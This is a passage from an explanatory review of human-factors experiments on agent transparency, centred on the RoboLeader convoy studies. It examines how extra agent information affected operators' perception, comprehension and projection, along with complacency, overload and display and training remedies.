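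However, participants found almost exactly the same number of hostile targets. These targets appeared in the camera views, so participants should have found more if they were watching the cameras more closely. Any extra attention may have gone to civilians and objects that did not count as targets, but the target scores provide no evidence of this. Wrong acceptances took 7.9 seconds in the most transparent condition and 6.1 seconds with reasons alone. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .087), but wrong acceptances might have been faster, not slower, if participants were accepting recommendations without checking them.

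The lower ratings for time pressure and frustration are hard to interpret, because people might feel less rushed either when a decision is easier or when they have stopped trying to get it right. The differences also missed the stricter significance threshold that Wright and colleagues set because they were testing six parts of the workload questionnaire.

Both explanations also have to account for the simulation pausing from when a participant acknowledged a recommendation until they accepted or rejected it. Because of this pause, the time they took to decide did not affect how long they could watch the moving scene. Any extra time they spent on the cameras must have come mostly from the rest of the mission, when they were supposed to be following the map and the commander's messages.

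The group averages may also combine results from two kinds of participant. Twelve people in the experiment made all 18 route decisions correctly, and six of them were in the most transparent condition. The extra information may have made the task easier for them while others in the same group gave up on it. Neglect better explains the rise in wrong acceptances, but the evidence that it also raised SA1 is weak. A more direct test would be to check whether the participants with the highest SA1 scores also accepted the most bad recommendations.

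### What eye movements can show

The same group studied participants' eye movements to try to find out why they accepted bad advice. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used an area-of-interest analysis, which divides the screen into regions and compares how people look at each. A complacent operator would tend to accept a recommendation without checking the map or the messages, whereas an overloaded operator would look at them and still reach the wrong answer.

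The researchers concluded that participants who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those in the most transparent condition were more likely to have been overwhelmed and to have had difficulty putting the information together. If so, the two groups made similar numbers of wrong acceptances for different reasons, and complacent operators would need a reason to check while overwhelmed ones would need a clearer message.

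Overload is hard to reconcile with the neglect explanation, because people who are struggling with route information are not ignoring it. The two explanations could both be true if participants struggled at first and then gave up, or if some struggled while others ignored the information. Comparing gaze records from early and late missions could help distinguish these possibilities, because participants who gave up would look at the agent's messages less and less.

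The eye-movement analysis also left open whether the amount of information or its type was the problem. The amount seems an unlikely cause, since the most transparent messages were only a few characters longer, with additions such as "TOR: 1 [hr]", for the time of report. In their 2018 review, the Army group described this item as ambiguous and potentially difficult to interpret. An operator who learns that a bomb report is an hour old still has to judge whether the bomb is there. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five transparency studies, including earlier reports from this group. She also thought that too much information might overwhelm operators, and called for more research into the psychological mechanisms.

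Cruder eye measures were inconclusive. Wright and colleagues found no significant differences between conditions in pupil size or in the number and length of fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point, but they had complete eye data for only 36 of the 60 participants. They also averaged these measures over whole missions, which would hide any difference that occurred only around the six route decisions in each. Long fixations are hard to interpret too, because they can indicate deep thought, a difficult search or daydreaming.

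Even a good record of gaze is an imperfect guide to perception, because people can look at something without taking it in and can learn about an alarm by hearing it. In the anaesthesia experiment, doctors whose gaze was closer to the SEEV benchmark scored higher on Level 1 questions. But Grundgeiger and colleagues describe a study of air traffic controllers in which the time spent looking at an aircraft explained only 7 per cent of the variation in Level 1 scores. In a gauge-monitoring task, the correlation between glances at the relevant area and scores on freeze probes was just 0.10.

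### What the SA1 questions left out

The SA1 questions in Experiment 1 were about objects and people in the simulated surroundings, such as those the convoy passed. They did not test whether participants had read the agent's reason, noticed the age of the report or seen the hazard icon on the map. A participant could ignore every message from RoboLeader and still get a perfect SA1 score. The score of 3.85 is therefore evidence of how well people watched the scene, but does not show whether they perceived the information the experimenters had added. To test this, the commander would have had to ask something like "How old was the report behind the last recommendation?"

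A low SA1 score need not mean low SA2 or SA3 scores. In Endsley's model, comprehension depends only on perceiving the relevant things. The route decision depended on icons and messages, so someone could understand it without remembering a parked car. The participants who saw reasons alone had the lowest average SA1 score and the highest average SA2 score of the three groups, although the SA2 differences were not statistically significant.

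## Comprehension: when more task information helps

Comprehension is mostly putting facts together. An operator who has seen every icon on the map still has to combine them, compare the result with the mission's aim, and add knowledge the map cannot show, such as what a rifle can do to an armoured vehicle. Wright and colleagues point out that the operator also has to judge whether earlier reports still apply.

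If comprehension works like this, a single missing fact can badly impair it. For example, an operator cannot compare two roads while knowing the hazards on only one.

### A route choice with half the facts

Suppose that the convoy has to reach a depot within an hour. There is a gunfire icon beside the bridge on the planned road, but the agent recommends keeping to that road anyway. These are the (invented) facts:

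| | Bridge road | Eastern road |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving time | 40 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Hazard | Rifle fire at the bridge | Mines near the village |
| Expected delay | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 50 minutes | 75 minutes |

If the map shows hazards only on the planned road, the operator compares 50 minutes under fire with 45 minutes on a road that looks clear. The agent seems to have made a mistake, so a conscientious operator would override it, and the convoy would run into the mines. If the map also shows the mines, the recommendation makes sense, because the operator knows that the vehicles' armour will stop rifle fire but may not stop a mine, and that the eastern road would miss the deadline.

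An operator whose map is missing one of two icons and an operator who sees both but never did the calculation will give the same wrong answer to a probe such as "Which road will get the convoy to the depot in time?" Adding the missing icon would help only the first operator, because the second already has the information and needs to think harder about it.

Participants in Experiment 1 had such a gap, because their map could show a reason to leave the current road but never a reason to avoid the alternative. In Experiment 2 the map showed potential hazards on both roads, and *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) reports higher SA2 scores than in Experiment 1 in two of the three transparency conditions. The best explanation is that the fuller map let participants answer questions that those in Experiment 1 had to guess at. This explanation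 does not require any difference in effort or ability.

When Wright and colleagues planned the experiments, they did not know whether operators accepted RoboLeader's bad advice because they had fallen out of the loop or because they recognised that they knew too little to overrule it, which would be sensible with an incomplete map. With the fuller map in Experiment 2, participants rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations at every level of transparency and generally reported trusting it less. Some of the compliance in Experiment 1 therefore probably came from people who deferred because they had no grounds for disagreeing.

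Operators can reject more advice without understanding the situation better, though. An operator who sees any icon on the agent's proposed road may reject good advice without weighing that icon against the one on the other road. The SA2 scores are more direct evidence of comprehension because the questions were about the situation, not the agent's advice.

### When the agent's reason adds little

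An agent can state the missing fact in its message. If RoboLeader's message in the depot example read "Keep to the bridge road: mines on the eastern road", an operator whose map showed hazards on only one road would learn what the other operator could already see. The reason mostly repeats what an operator with both icons knows. It may confirm that the agent has taken the mines into account, which helps the operator judge the agent but adds nothing about the roads.

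This could explain why the extra task information made no difference to SA2 in the middle condition, where participants saw RoboLeader's reasons without the age of the report. Suppose that the map and the reason carry the same fact, so that an operator understands the choice as well as the better of the two sources allows:

comprehension = max(m, r)

Here m is the share of route choices the operator could understand from the map alone, and r is the share they could understand from the agent's reason alone. Suppose the fuller map raises m from 0.5 to 0.7, but adding the age of the report makes a clear reason ambiguous and lowers r from 0.7 to 0.3.

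| Condition | r | Comprehension with one road's hazards | Comprehension with both roads' hazards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reasons alone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reasons and age of report | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The invented numbers reproduce the pattern of gains and fit two other results. In Experiment 1, the group given only reasons had the highest average SA2 score. In Experiment 2, where every participant had the fuller map, Wright found that access to the agent's reasoning did not improve situation awareness.

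It is easy to build a formula that fits known results. This one predicts that the middle group's lead in Experiment 1 should be as large as the gains elsewhere, but that lead was not statistically significant. The gains also may not have really differed between conditions. A significant gain in two conditions and a non-significant one in the third does not establish a difference, because a somewhat smaller gain in a group of about 20 people could easily fall short of significance. Researchers would have to test the gains against each other to show a real difference.

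An experiment could test the overlap explanation more directly by having the agent sometimes give a reason that is shown on the map and sometimes one that is not, such as a fuel shortage in the lead vehicle. If this explanation is right, reasons missing from the map should raise comprehension even when the operator can see the hazards on both roads.

The most transparent condition needs a different explanation, because those participants were given plenty of reasoning and still gained from the fuller map. The age of a report matters only in combination with other facts. With hazards visible on both roads, an operator who reads that the report of mines is an hour old can at least ask whether the choice would change if the mines were gone. In the depot example it would, because without the mines the eastern road takes 45 minutes and nobody is shooting at the convoy.

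Participants in Experiment 2 who received the ambiguous information had higher comprehension (SA2) scores than their counterparts in Experiment 1. But they made worse route decisions, and made them more quickly, than others in Experiment 2 who had the same map without that information. Wright found that adding the information appeared to encourage complacency.

### Conclusions the operator did not work out

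So far, extra information has helped because it gave operators material to reason with. When operators receive only an agent's recommendation, they may understand less of what it is based on, because it comes from reasoning they did not do themselves. This is one of the main explanations for the out-of-the-loop effect.

In a classic experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reaches decisions from stored knowledge. Participants kept different amounts of control. The system then failed, and they had to navigate without it. Those with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris listed several possible causes of the general difficulty people have in taking over when automation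 fails, including fading skills, poor vigilance, changes in feedback, and a shift from active to passive processing of information.

Later accounts of this experiment can leave opposite impressions. Wright and colleagues write that an intermediate level of automation was partly effective at keeping operators in the loop, since it raised their Level 1 awareness but not their Level 2 awareness, which might suggest that automation improved perception. A 2014 meta-analysis records the same experiment as showing a strong fall in awareness as automation increased, with a rank correlation of −0.84, and could leave a reader thinking that automation harmed awareness altogether.

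Both accounts can be right. "Partly effective" at keeping people in the loop implies a comparison with heavier automation, whereas the correlation covers all the conditions and combines the levels of awareness into one result. Neither account indicates that automation improved comprehension. Wright and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that more automation makes people engage more passively and understand less, which matters most in tasks that require problem-solving.

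Passive processing would produce this split between the levels. A participant watching an expert system has time to look at the road conditions and may remember them well. But the system compares them, and people tend to remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, a finding known as the generation effect.

RoboLeader's operator is in a similar position. RoboLeader is at the fifth level of a common ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a human doing everything to a computer that ignores the human. At this level, the agent proposes one action and carries it out if the operator approves. An operator can do that job by pressing "accept" 18 times. The fuller map in Experiment 2 let operators work out the answer independently, but they didn't have to.

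### How general the effect is

The 2014 meta-analysis, by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Automation has a higher degree if it does more of a given stage of the work or takes over later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With higher degrees of automation, people generally did better while the automation worked and worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

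Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments that had results for it, did not change in four and rose in two. The team summarised each experiment with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that is −1 if awareness always falls when automation increases and +1 if it always rises. The average tau was −0.29.

This result is weak support for the claim that automation reduces comprehension. The reported p-value of .049 comes from a one-sided test for a decrease, and a two-sided test would have given about .10. The researchers also did not separate perception, comprehension and projection. Their measure of awareness combined freeze probes and self-ratings with operators' errors, such as following wrong advice. Counting those errors as lost awareness assumes part of what the analysis was meant to test.

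The most useful result for designers of decision aids is that the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in the six experiments where the heavier automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, compared with −0.34 overall. The researchers suggested that choosing actions for themselves helps people stay aware of the situation. RoboLeader recommends a route, so by this distinction it is riskier than a map that displayed both hazards without recommending anything.

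One of the two experiments that went the other way is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested 30 people on a dynamic control task and found higher situation awareness when the computer made the decisions. If working out the answer were always the best way to understand a situation, awareness should have fallen. Perhaps participants freed from choosing had more attention left for the rest of the display. Freed attention may also have raised some SA1 scores in the RoboLeader experiments, but it would help comprehension only if people used it to think.

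### Evidence from experienced operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who weren't students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. The two researchers, who work on process control, doubt that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours apply to a nuclear control room.

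*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked on realistic problems in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room. The operators followed test procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The effect was large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30. This statistic is the share of variation an effect accounts for after setting aside the other effects in the design.

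Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed while the procedure software kept working, and software that helps people manage faults might well help them manage that one. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have been too small to detect a difference in how well crews handled the failure.

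Wickens and colleagues' objection to the awareness measure is more interesting for the study of comprehension. The questions tested whether operators knew how important various plant readings were in a given situation, not what the readings were. They pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They thought the measure partly tested general knowledge about the plant.

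General knowledge alone cannot easily explain the rise, because the experiment compared the same crews at different degrees of automation, and a crew's knowledge of nuclear physics does not grow from one session to the next. Knowing which readings matter is also part of comprehension, since it means relating facts to goals, but it is only a part. In the depot example, it would mean knowing that mines on the eastern road would change the decision, but not whether there are any.

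However, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems when the automation did more, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Self-ratings often diverge from objective scores, so these reports do not invalidate the result, but they suggest that automation may have helped operators pick out what was important while leaving them feeling less involved.

In a recent experiment reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues varied the amount of information separately from the operator's control over the automation. Twenty-four US Army aviators performed several flight-related tasks at once, some of which automation could take over. The display was either transparent, showing the automation's state and rationale, or opaque, and the handover to automation was either voluntary or forced.

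Voluntary handovers strongly preserved comprehension (η² = 0.58). An account based on active involvement would predict this, because a pilot who decides to hand over a task has to consider its state. Transparent displays lowered comprehension and raised workload. These displays gave pilots more to read about the automation, while participants in RoboLeader's Experiment 2 got more facts about the roads they had to choose between, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

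### Who gained in Experiment 2

The fuller map did not help everyone equally. In Experiment 2, unlike in Experiment 1, Wright found that individual differences had notable effects on situation awareness, trust and performance. People with a larger working memory had higher comprehension (SA2) scores, and people with better spatial orientation also did better on comprehension when the display included the agent's reasoning.

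Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Wright and colleagues measured it with a reading span task, in which people remember items while reading sentences. Operators need this capacity to integrate information. In the depot example, the choice of road depends on five figures: two driving times, two delays and the deadline. An operator who forgets one while adding up the others has to go back to the map, and the next message may interrupt them before they finish. When only one road has hazards, there is less to hold in mind, so a large working memory helps less.

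Spatial orientation is the skill of relating a map to directions and positions in the world. It may matter more when the agent gives reasons because the operator has to connect the text of each reason with a place. The warning "mines on the eastern road" is of little help to an operator who cannot quickly tell which stretch of road it refers to, or which way the convoy will approach it. This explanation of the result is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

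Both findings need repeating in other groups of people. The researchers measured five traits: working memory, spatial orientation, spatial visualisation, attentional control and a general tendency towards complacency. Testing each trait against three levels of awareness would mean 15 comparisons. If the tests were independent and none of the traits made any difference, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 54 per cent.

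The working memory result is the more credible of the two because it follows from what comprehension requires. It also suggests that a display could help the people who gained least by adding up the times and showing "50 minutes" beside one road and "75 minutes" beside the other. The operator would then compare two figures with the deadline instead of combining five, and would still choose the road.

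## Projection: why foresight may suffer when information accumulates

Psychologists often describe projection as mental simulation, in which a person starts from the present and uses what they know about how things change to work out what happens next. This takes working memory, which *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* describes as serving all three levels of situation awareness. Pilots use it to retain the facts they perceive, combine those facts with stored knowledge, and simulate how the situation will develop.

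If projection needs more working memory than the other levels, it should be the first to suffer when a display gets fuller. Projection (SA3) scores in the most transparent RoboLeader condition were lower with the fuller map, which seems to fit, though the reason is less clear than this suggests.

### What a forecast requires

Recognising a hazard takes one comparison. The convoy operator sees an icon beside the bridge and remembers that it stands for gunfire. The icon stays on the map, so the operator does not have to keep it in mind.

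Suppose the operator now has to judge whether the convoy will be safe at the bridge. The convoy is 10 km away and travelling at 30 km/h, there is fog on the last 3 km, and a friendly patrol expects to clear the gunman in 25 minutes. The operator has to:

1. Work out the arrival time without fog, which is 20 minutes.
2. Adjust it for the fog. If the fog halves the convoy's speed, the first 7 km take 14 minutes and the last 3 km take 12, which makes 26 minutes.
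3. Remember the 26 minutes while finding out when the patrol will finish.
4. Compare the two times, and consider what happens if either estimate is wrong.

The convoy should arrive one minute after the patrol has finished. If the fog lifts, the convoy will arrive five minutes too early, and if the patrol is late, the convoy may come under fire whatever the weather. These two uncertain events produce four possible outcomes, and the convoy is safe only if the fog stays and the patrol finishes on time.

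The intermediate results, such as the 14 minutes, exist only in the operator's head. An operator who is interrupted and forgets the fog adjustment gets 20 minutes instead of 26 and reaches the opposite conclusion about the bridge.

Experienced operators can skip much of this. Someone who has driven the road in fog many times may simply know that it takes about 25 minutes. Working memory should therefore matter most to novices, and most RoboLeader participants were young people with about an hour and a half of training.

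### Does working memory predict projection?

In *Individual differences in working memory affect situation awareness*, Gutzwiller (2011) tested 99 novices. They took three memory tests, and the results were consistent enough to combine into one measure of working memory. One task measured Level 1 awareness, and another measured Level 3 indirectly, by how well people responded to future events. Working memory predicted Level 3 but not Level 1. Gutzwiller and his adviser, Benjamin Clegg, published an article on the same question in 2013.

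The indirect measure is a strength of the experiment because, unlike SAGAT, it does not rely on recall, so people with good memories had no built-in advantage.

However, the difference between the levels may be smaller than it sounds. With 99 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant in an ordinary two-sided test. Correlations of 0.22 for Level 3 and 0.17 for Level 1 would be practically equal, yet only the first would be significant. Gutzwiller also used a different task for each level, which could explain some of the difference.

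The RoboLeader results suggest the opposite. In Experiment 2, Wright and colleagues found that the reading span test predicted SA1 and SA2 scores but not SA3 scores, and in Experiment 1 it predicted none of them. With 60 participants, they would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 about a third of the time, so they may have missed a real link. But they did find links at SA1 and SA2, where Gutzwiller's result suggests the links should be weaker.

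The type of memory tested may explain part of the disagreement. Reading span is a verbal test, whereas predicting a convoy's progress along a road is largely spatial. In Experiment 1, people who were better at rotating objects in their heads had higher SA3 scores, and in Experiment 2 SA3 correlated with spatial orientation (|r| = 0.27; lower scores on that test are better). Similarly, *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* reports that spatial working memory was the best predictor of awareness among novice pilots, and that its importance varied with expertise.

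Another possibility is that working memory matters only when the task is complicated enough. *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists* found that people with more working memory did better in a cycling game when it analysed adults and children aged nine and ten together, but not within either age group. Adults were better at both the memory test and the game, so pooling the groups produced a correlation that memory itself may not have caused. The same paper describes an experiment by Jipp and Ackerman in which working memory did influence awareness in a highly automated air traffic control task. Jipp and Ackerman thought working memory mattered when people needed very complex mental models.

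Other research suggests that the link between working memory and projection weakens with practice and depends on whether the experimenter covers the display during questions. There is reasonable evidence that working memory helps novices project in some tasks, but much weaker evidence that projection depends on working memory more than comprehension does.

### Nine items, one forecast

Just after each decision point, the commander asked RoboLeader's operators to rate how safe their current route would be, on a four-step scale from completely safe to completely unsafe. The SA3 score was based on these ratings. In the most transparent condition, the average score was 8.10 in Experiment 1 and 2.00 in Experiment 2 (p = .021). These figures come from Wright and colleagues' technical report on both experiments, which elsewhere gives the Experiment 1 average as 6.15. That would make the difference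 non-significant (p ≈ .13).

In Experiment 1, a typical message in this condition contained two items that bore on safety: a possible roadside bomb, and the age of the report about it. In Experiment 2 a typical message covered three hazards and gave each one a weight, which indicated how much it had counted in RoboLeader's recommendation:

| Hazard | Weight | Age of report |
|---|---|---|
| Possible roadside bomb | High | 1 hour |
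| Possible sniper | Medium | 2 hours |
| Dense fog | Low | 4 hours |

The operator therefore had to turn nine items into one safety rating. The messages covered hazards on both roads, so the operator also had to use the map to work out which of the three applied to the chosen road.

Counting items somewhat exaggerates the burden. People can group each hazard with its weight and age and think of three things instead of nine. Participants also had time to read, because the simulation paused while they decided.

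### Overload

The simplest explanation is that nine items were too many. One way to check is to compare the number of items with the SA3 scores in all three conditions:

| Condition | Items in a typical message, Exp. 1 → Exp. 2 | SA3, Exp. 1 | SA3, Exp. 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 → 0 | 1.90 | 2.90 | +1.00 |
| Reasons alone | 1 → 6 | 3.35 | 0.45 | −2.90 |
| Reasons and age of report | 2 → 9 | 8.10 | 2.00 | −6.10 |

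The score fell further as Wright and colleagues added more items. The extra icons on the map cannot be the whole cause, because scores did not fall among participants who saw the same icons but no reasons. This is the best evidence for overload, but it is not strong. The changes in the top and bottom rows differ by 7.1 points, with a standard error of about 4, and only the fall in the bottom row is significant by itself.

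The scores within Experiment 2 are harder to reconcile with overload. Participants averaged 2.00 if they received nine items, 0.45 if they received six, and 2.90 if they received none. These differences are small compared with the spread between individuals. If the long messages had overwhelmed people's ability to think ahead, the group that never saw them should have scored clearly higher.

The unusual score in the table is the 8.10 in Experiment 1, since the other five all lie between 0.45 and 3.35. The most transparent group in Experiment 2 did about as well as the other groups, but without the advantage that its counterpart had in Experiment 1. Asking why the age of a report helped in one experiment and not in the other may therefore be more useful than asking what damaged projection.

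The workload measures don't support the overload explanation either. In the most transparent condition, the average questionnaire score was 60.70 in Experiment 1 and 61.48 in Experiment 2, and pupil size was almost identical in the two experiments. Within Experiment 2, the group with the longest messages gave the lowest rating for mental demand, 72 out of 100, compared with 84 in the group without reasons.

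Those measures could have missed a brief overload. Participants filled in the questionnaire once, after all three missions, and the eye measures were averaged over whole missions, but each forecast took only seconds. One sign of strain in Experiment 2 was that participants with the longest messages detected about 40 hostile targets, compared with 48 in the group that saw reasons alone (p = .052). People who are short of capacity often keep up their performance on the main task while doing worse on a secondary one.

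Decision times suggest that people coped by ignoring some of the information. In Experiment 2, the average decision took 12.53 seconds with six items and 12.52 seconds with nine. Participants apparently spent no extra time on the three report ages and may have ignored them.

Wright and colleagues judged from eye movements that the group in the most transparent condition of Experiment 1 was overwhelmed, yet this group had the highest SA3 score in either experiment. If that judgement is right, people can be overwhelmed by a route decision and still forecast the route's safety fairly well, so overload is a less convincing explanation for a low SA3 score.

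### Ambiguity

Participants knew that the number in the message was the report's age, but nobody had told them how to use it. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation of the experiments.

The right way to use it depends on the hazard. A roadside bomb stays until somebody removes or detonates it, while a sniper can leave at any moment and fog may lift within hours. A simple model of this gives each kind of hazard a half-life, the time after which half of such hazards have gone:

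chance that the hazard remains = 0.5^(age of report ÷ half-life)

With invented half-lives, the message works out like this:

| Hazard | Age of report | Half-life | Chance it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside bomb | 1 hour | 12 hours | 94% |
| Sniper | 2 hours | 2 hours | 50% |
| Fog | 4 hours | 2 hours | 25% |

If the bomb is on the other road, the chance that the chosen road is clear of both remaining hazards is 0.50 × 0.75, or about 38 per cent. If the bomb is on the chosen road as well, the chance is about 2 per cent. Operators are not expected to do this arithmetic, but a good intuitive judgement has to approximate it. An operator who has no idea how long snipers stay in one place cannot do that, however much working memory they have.

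Even with the half-lives, the operator would have to decide whether a 38 per cent chance of a clear road counts as "somewhat safe" or "somewhat unsafe". The operator might also not know whether RoboLeader gave the fog a low weight because fog is a minor hazard or because the report was four hours old. If the weight already reflects the report's age, an operator who discounts the fog for its age is counting that age twice.

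One objection is that report ages were just as unexplained in Experiment 1, yet SA3 scores there rose with transparency. Wright and colleagues had predicted that the ambiguity would lower SA3 in that experiment too. The overall difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = .067), but a test for a steady upward trend was significant (p = .041).

Ambiguity may be harmless when there is only one hazard. An operator who reads that a single report is six hours old can apply a crude rule of thumb, such as "old reports are probably out of date", and get an answer. With three reports of different ages, about hazards of different seriousness on two roads, the same rule gives three answers and no way to combine them. People might then reasonably give up on using the ages, which would also explain why they took no longer to deal with the longer message.

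This account combines ambiguity with quantity and fits the results better than either does alone. But it was made to fit those results after they were known, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

### Reliance on the agent

Participants may also have stopped forecasting for themselves and adopted RoboLeader's judgement. The weights could have encouraged this because they gave participants the agent's ready-made assessment of each hazard.

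The main evidence comes from decision times in Experiment 2. Wrong decisions took an average of 12.65 seconds in the most transparent condition and 15.21 seconds with reasons alone (p = .055). Wright and colleagues thought the quicker errors could indicate complacency in some participants. But when they compare the two experiments later in their report, the same two averages appear as 14.77 and 15.58 seconds, which are nearly equal. The later figures also have a much larger spread in the most transparent condition. A few very slow responses may explain the discrepancy. If so, the evidence for quick errors depends on how the researchers handled those responses.

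Reliance on the agent also changed in the wrong direction to explain the SA3 scores. In the most transparent condition, the average trust rating fell from 61.60 in Experiment 1 to 52.00 in Experiment 2, and the average number of good recommendations that participants rejected, out of 12, rose from 0.34 to 3.10. If relying on the agent lowers SA3 scores, they should have been lower in Experiment 1, where participants relied on it more.

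Relying on the agent might even have raised the SA3 scores. RoboLeader was right at 12 of the 18 decision points. Suppose an operator accepts every recommendation and rates every resulting route as safe, without projecting anything. If that rating is correct exactly when the recommendation is, and a right answer scores plus one and a wrong answer minus one, the operator's SA3 score is 12 − 6 = 6, three times the average in the most transparent condition of Experiment 2.

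Deference to RoboLeader did not reliably produce high SA3 scores in Experiment 1. The group that scored 8.10 rated the agent as more trustworthy than any other group did, but the group without reasons accepted even more of the agent's bad advice and scored only 1.90.

In Experiment 2, people with a greater general tendency towards complacency had lower SA3 scores (r = −0.25), which gives the reliance explanation some support. However, the same people reported trusting RoboLeader less and rejected more of its good advice, so the complacency questionnaire did not simply measure willingness to follow the agent's suggestions.

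### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different remedy, and a different pattern of mistakes:

| Explanation | What should raise SA3 | Where the wrong forecasts should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Fewer hazards per message, with the ages still unexplained | After the longest messages, whether or not the agent was right |
| Ambiguity | The same message, after teaching operators how quickly each hazard changes | Where the right answer depends on how old a report is |
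| Reliance | Asking operators for their own forecast before they see the recommendation | After the agent's wrong recommendations |

Researchers could check part of the last column with existing data. Participants answered an SA3 question after each of RoboLeader's six bad recommendations and each of its 12 good ones. If they were relying on the agent's judgement, they should have made more mistakes per question after the bad recommendations. A similar error rate after both kinds would count against reliance.

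Testing the remedies would take a new experiment with four groups. Each group would see either one hazard or three, and only half the groups would be taught how to use report ages. If overload is the cause, three hazards should lower SA3 scores even after the teaching. If ambiguity alone is the cause, the teaching should help just as much with one hazard as with three. If the combined account is right, the teaching should help mainly with three.

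### Displays that draw the future

A designer can spare the operator some of the simulation by showing its result. The map could mark where the convoy will be in 10, 20 and 30 minutes, so that the operator does not have to work out 26 minutes from a distance, a speed and a patch of fog. None of RoboLeader's messages included such a forecast, only the information needed to make one.

Predictive displays do help people control systems. In an experiment that Yin, Wickens and colleagues published in 2015, fifty people without professional experience ran a simulated mixing process, either with no prediction on the screen or with one of four kinds. More detailed predictions generally helped more, but an intermediate level of detail gave the best results overall. Such displays are well suited to slow industrial processes, because the effect of an adjustment may not appear for some time and people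 find delays hard to imagine.

Better control does not show that the participants foresaw more, because they could have steered by the predicted line without picturing the process. Similarly, in the robotic mule experiment in the Army group's 2018 review, people predicted the robot's behavior better once the screen showed the robot's own forecasts, but they may have just read those forecasts.

Experimenters can separate reading a prediction from foreseeing by asking about something the display does not show. If the screen gives the convoy's arrival time, they could ask when it would arrive if it stopped for ten minutes to refuel, and whether the gunman would still be there. Operators with a working model of the situation can adjust the forecast, while those who have only read it must work out the answer from scratch. Experimenters could also remove the prediction without warning. Suppose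 that operators with a predictive display answer 85 per cent of questions correctly, but only 45 per cent when it disappears, and that a group who never had one answers 50 per cent correctly. The whole benefit would then have come from reading the display, which might have slightly weakened the operators' own foresight.

Relying on the agent's predictions is acceptable in some jobs. If the predictions are nearly always right, the operator can spend the saved effort elsewhere. Relying on them is a bigger problem when the operator's job is to catch the agent's mistakes, because a prediction based on an old report looks exactly like one based on a new report unless the designer makes the difference visible.

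Designers can do this without adding more numbers. The map could fade an icon as its report ages, at a rate that suits the hazard, so that a four-hour-old fog icon is almost transparent and an hour-old bomb icon is still solid. Instead of a single line, it could show a band that widens with distance to cover the range of positions the convoy might reach. Both designs let the operator see part of what they would otherwise have to calculate. They also build in the designer's assumptions about how long snipers stay, and operators need to know those assumptions to notice when one is wrong.

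### Training

Training can aim to increase an operator's memory or to reduce what the operator needs to remember. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, tried the first approach with 38 people in a flight simulator. For two weeks, 20 of them practised a dual n-back task, which involves following two streams of items and reporting when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier in the same stream. Their SAGAT scores rose significantly, while those of the 18 people in the control group did not.

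This is encouraging, but because SAGAT relies on recall, memory training could improve the score without improving understanding of the flight. The trained group also rated their own understanding more highly afterwards, but this may be because they expected to improve after two weeks of a demanding exercise. A score that combines all three levels would not show whether projection improved. An indirect test like Gutzwiller's, in which people respond to events instead of recalling facts, would be more convincing.

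Teaching people how information ages is cheaper and addresses a known gap in the RoboLeader experiments. Participants already had to score at least 90 per cent on tests of the icons and tasks to begin. A trainer could add a few rules, such as treating a sniper report as doubtful after two hours and a bomb report as valid until someone confirms that the bomb is gone. Participants could then practise on a dozen messages, rate the safety of each route and find out whether they were right. This feedback matters because an operator who rejects a route in a real mission seldom learns whether it would have been safe.

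## What other operator experiments found at each level

In the RoboLeader experiments, operators with a fuller map scored higher on comprehension in two conditions and lower on projection in one. Few other experiments could have detected opposite changes like these, because few report the levels separately. Nine of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review measured situation awareness. Some found that it improved with transparency, others found no effect, and none found a decline. But the review gives results by level for only one of the nine. In the other eight, comprehension could have risen and projection fallen by the same amount without changing the overall score.

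There is the least evidence about jobs like the one RoboLeader's operators did. Of the six experiments where participants responded to an agent's proposals, only one measured awareness. Its participants checked whether an agent's plans for a drone working with a helicopter violated the mission's constraints. When the display also showed the agent's reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainties, participants scored higher on SAGAT's freeze probes but did not rate their own awareness higher on SART.

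Earlier reviewers had even less evidence. Only one of the five experiments in Bhaskara's 2017 review measured awareness. Her 2020 review with Skinner and Loft also covered five experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that it found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately and possible evidence that it helps awareness. More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

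### The Autonomous Squad Member

The experiment with results by level is the Army group's study of the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. It decides for itself when to move forward, go around an obstacle or seek cover, and participants only monitor it.

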